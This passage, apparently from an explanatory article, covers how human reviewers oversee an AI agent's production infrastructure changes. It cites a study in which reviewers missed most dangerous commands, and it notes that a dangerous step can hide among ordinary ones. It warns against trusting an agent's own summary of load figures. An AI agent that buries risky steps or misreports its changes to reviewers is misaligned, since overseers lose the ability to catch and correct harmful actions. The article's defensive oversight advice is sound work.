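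The same study suggests that reducing the number of requests won't be enough, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even at the start of a session. Most of the improvement would have to come from better descriptions of the requests, and a larger request can hide a dangerous step among ordinary ones. For the fourth traffic move, the reviewer needs to see 1,000 queries compared with a capacity of 600, and software should calculate that comparison from the live system instead of taking it from the agent's summary.

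Test results can also help reviewers. AWS offers an agent that designs tests for a particular change, runs them in a copy of the customer's environment and gives reviewers the measurements, logs and a summary. Reviewers still have to consider what the tests left out, since the new database would have passed a test at Monday's traffic.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The shop can test its own reviewers with the study's method by occasionally sending them a dangerous request that can't run. If most of the reviewers approve it, the shop should stop the agent from making that kind of change until there is a better check.
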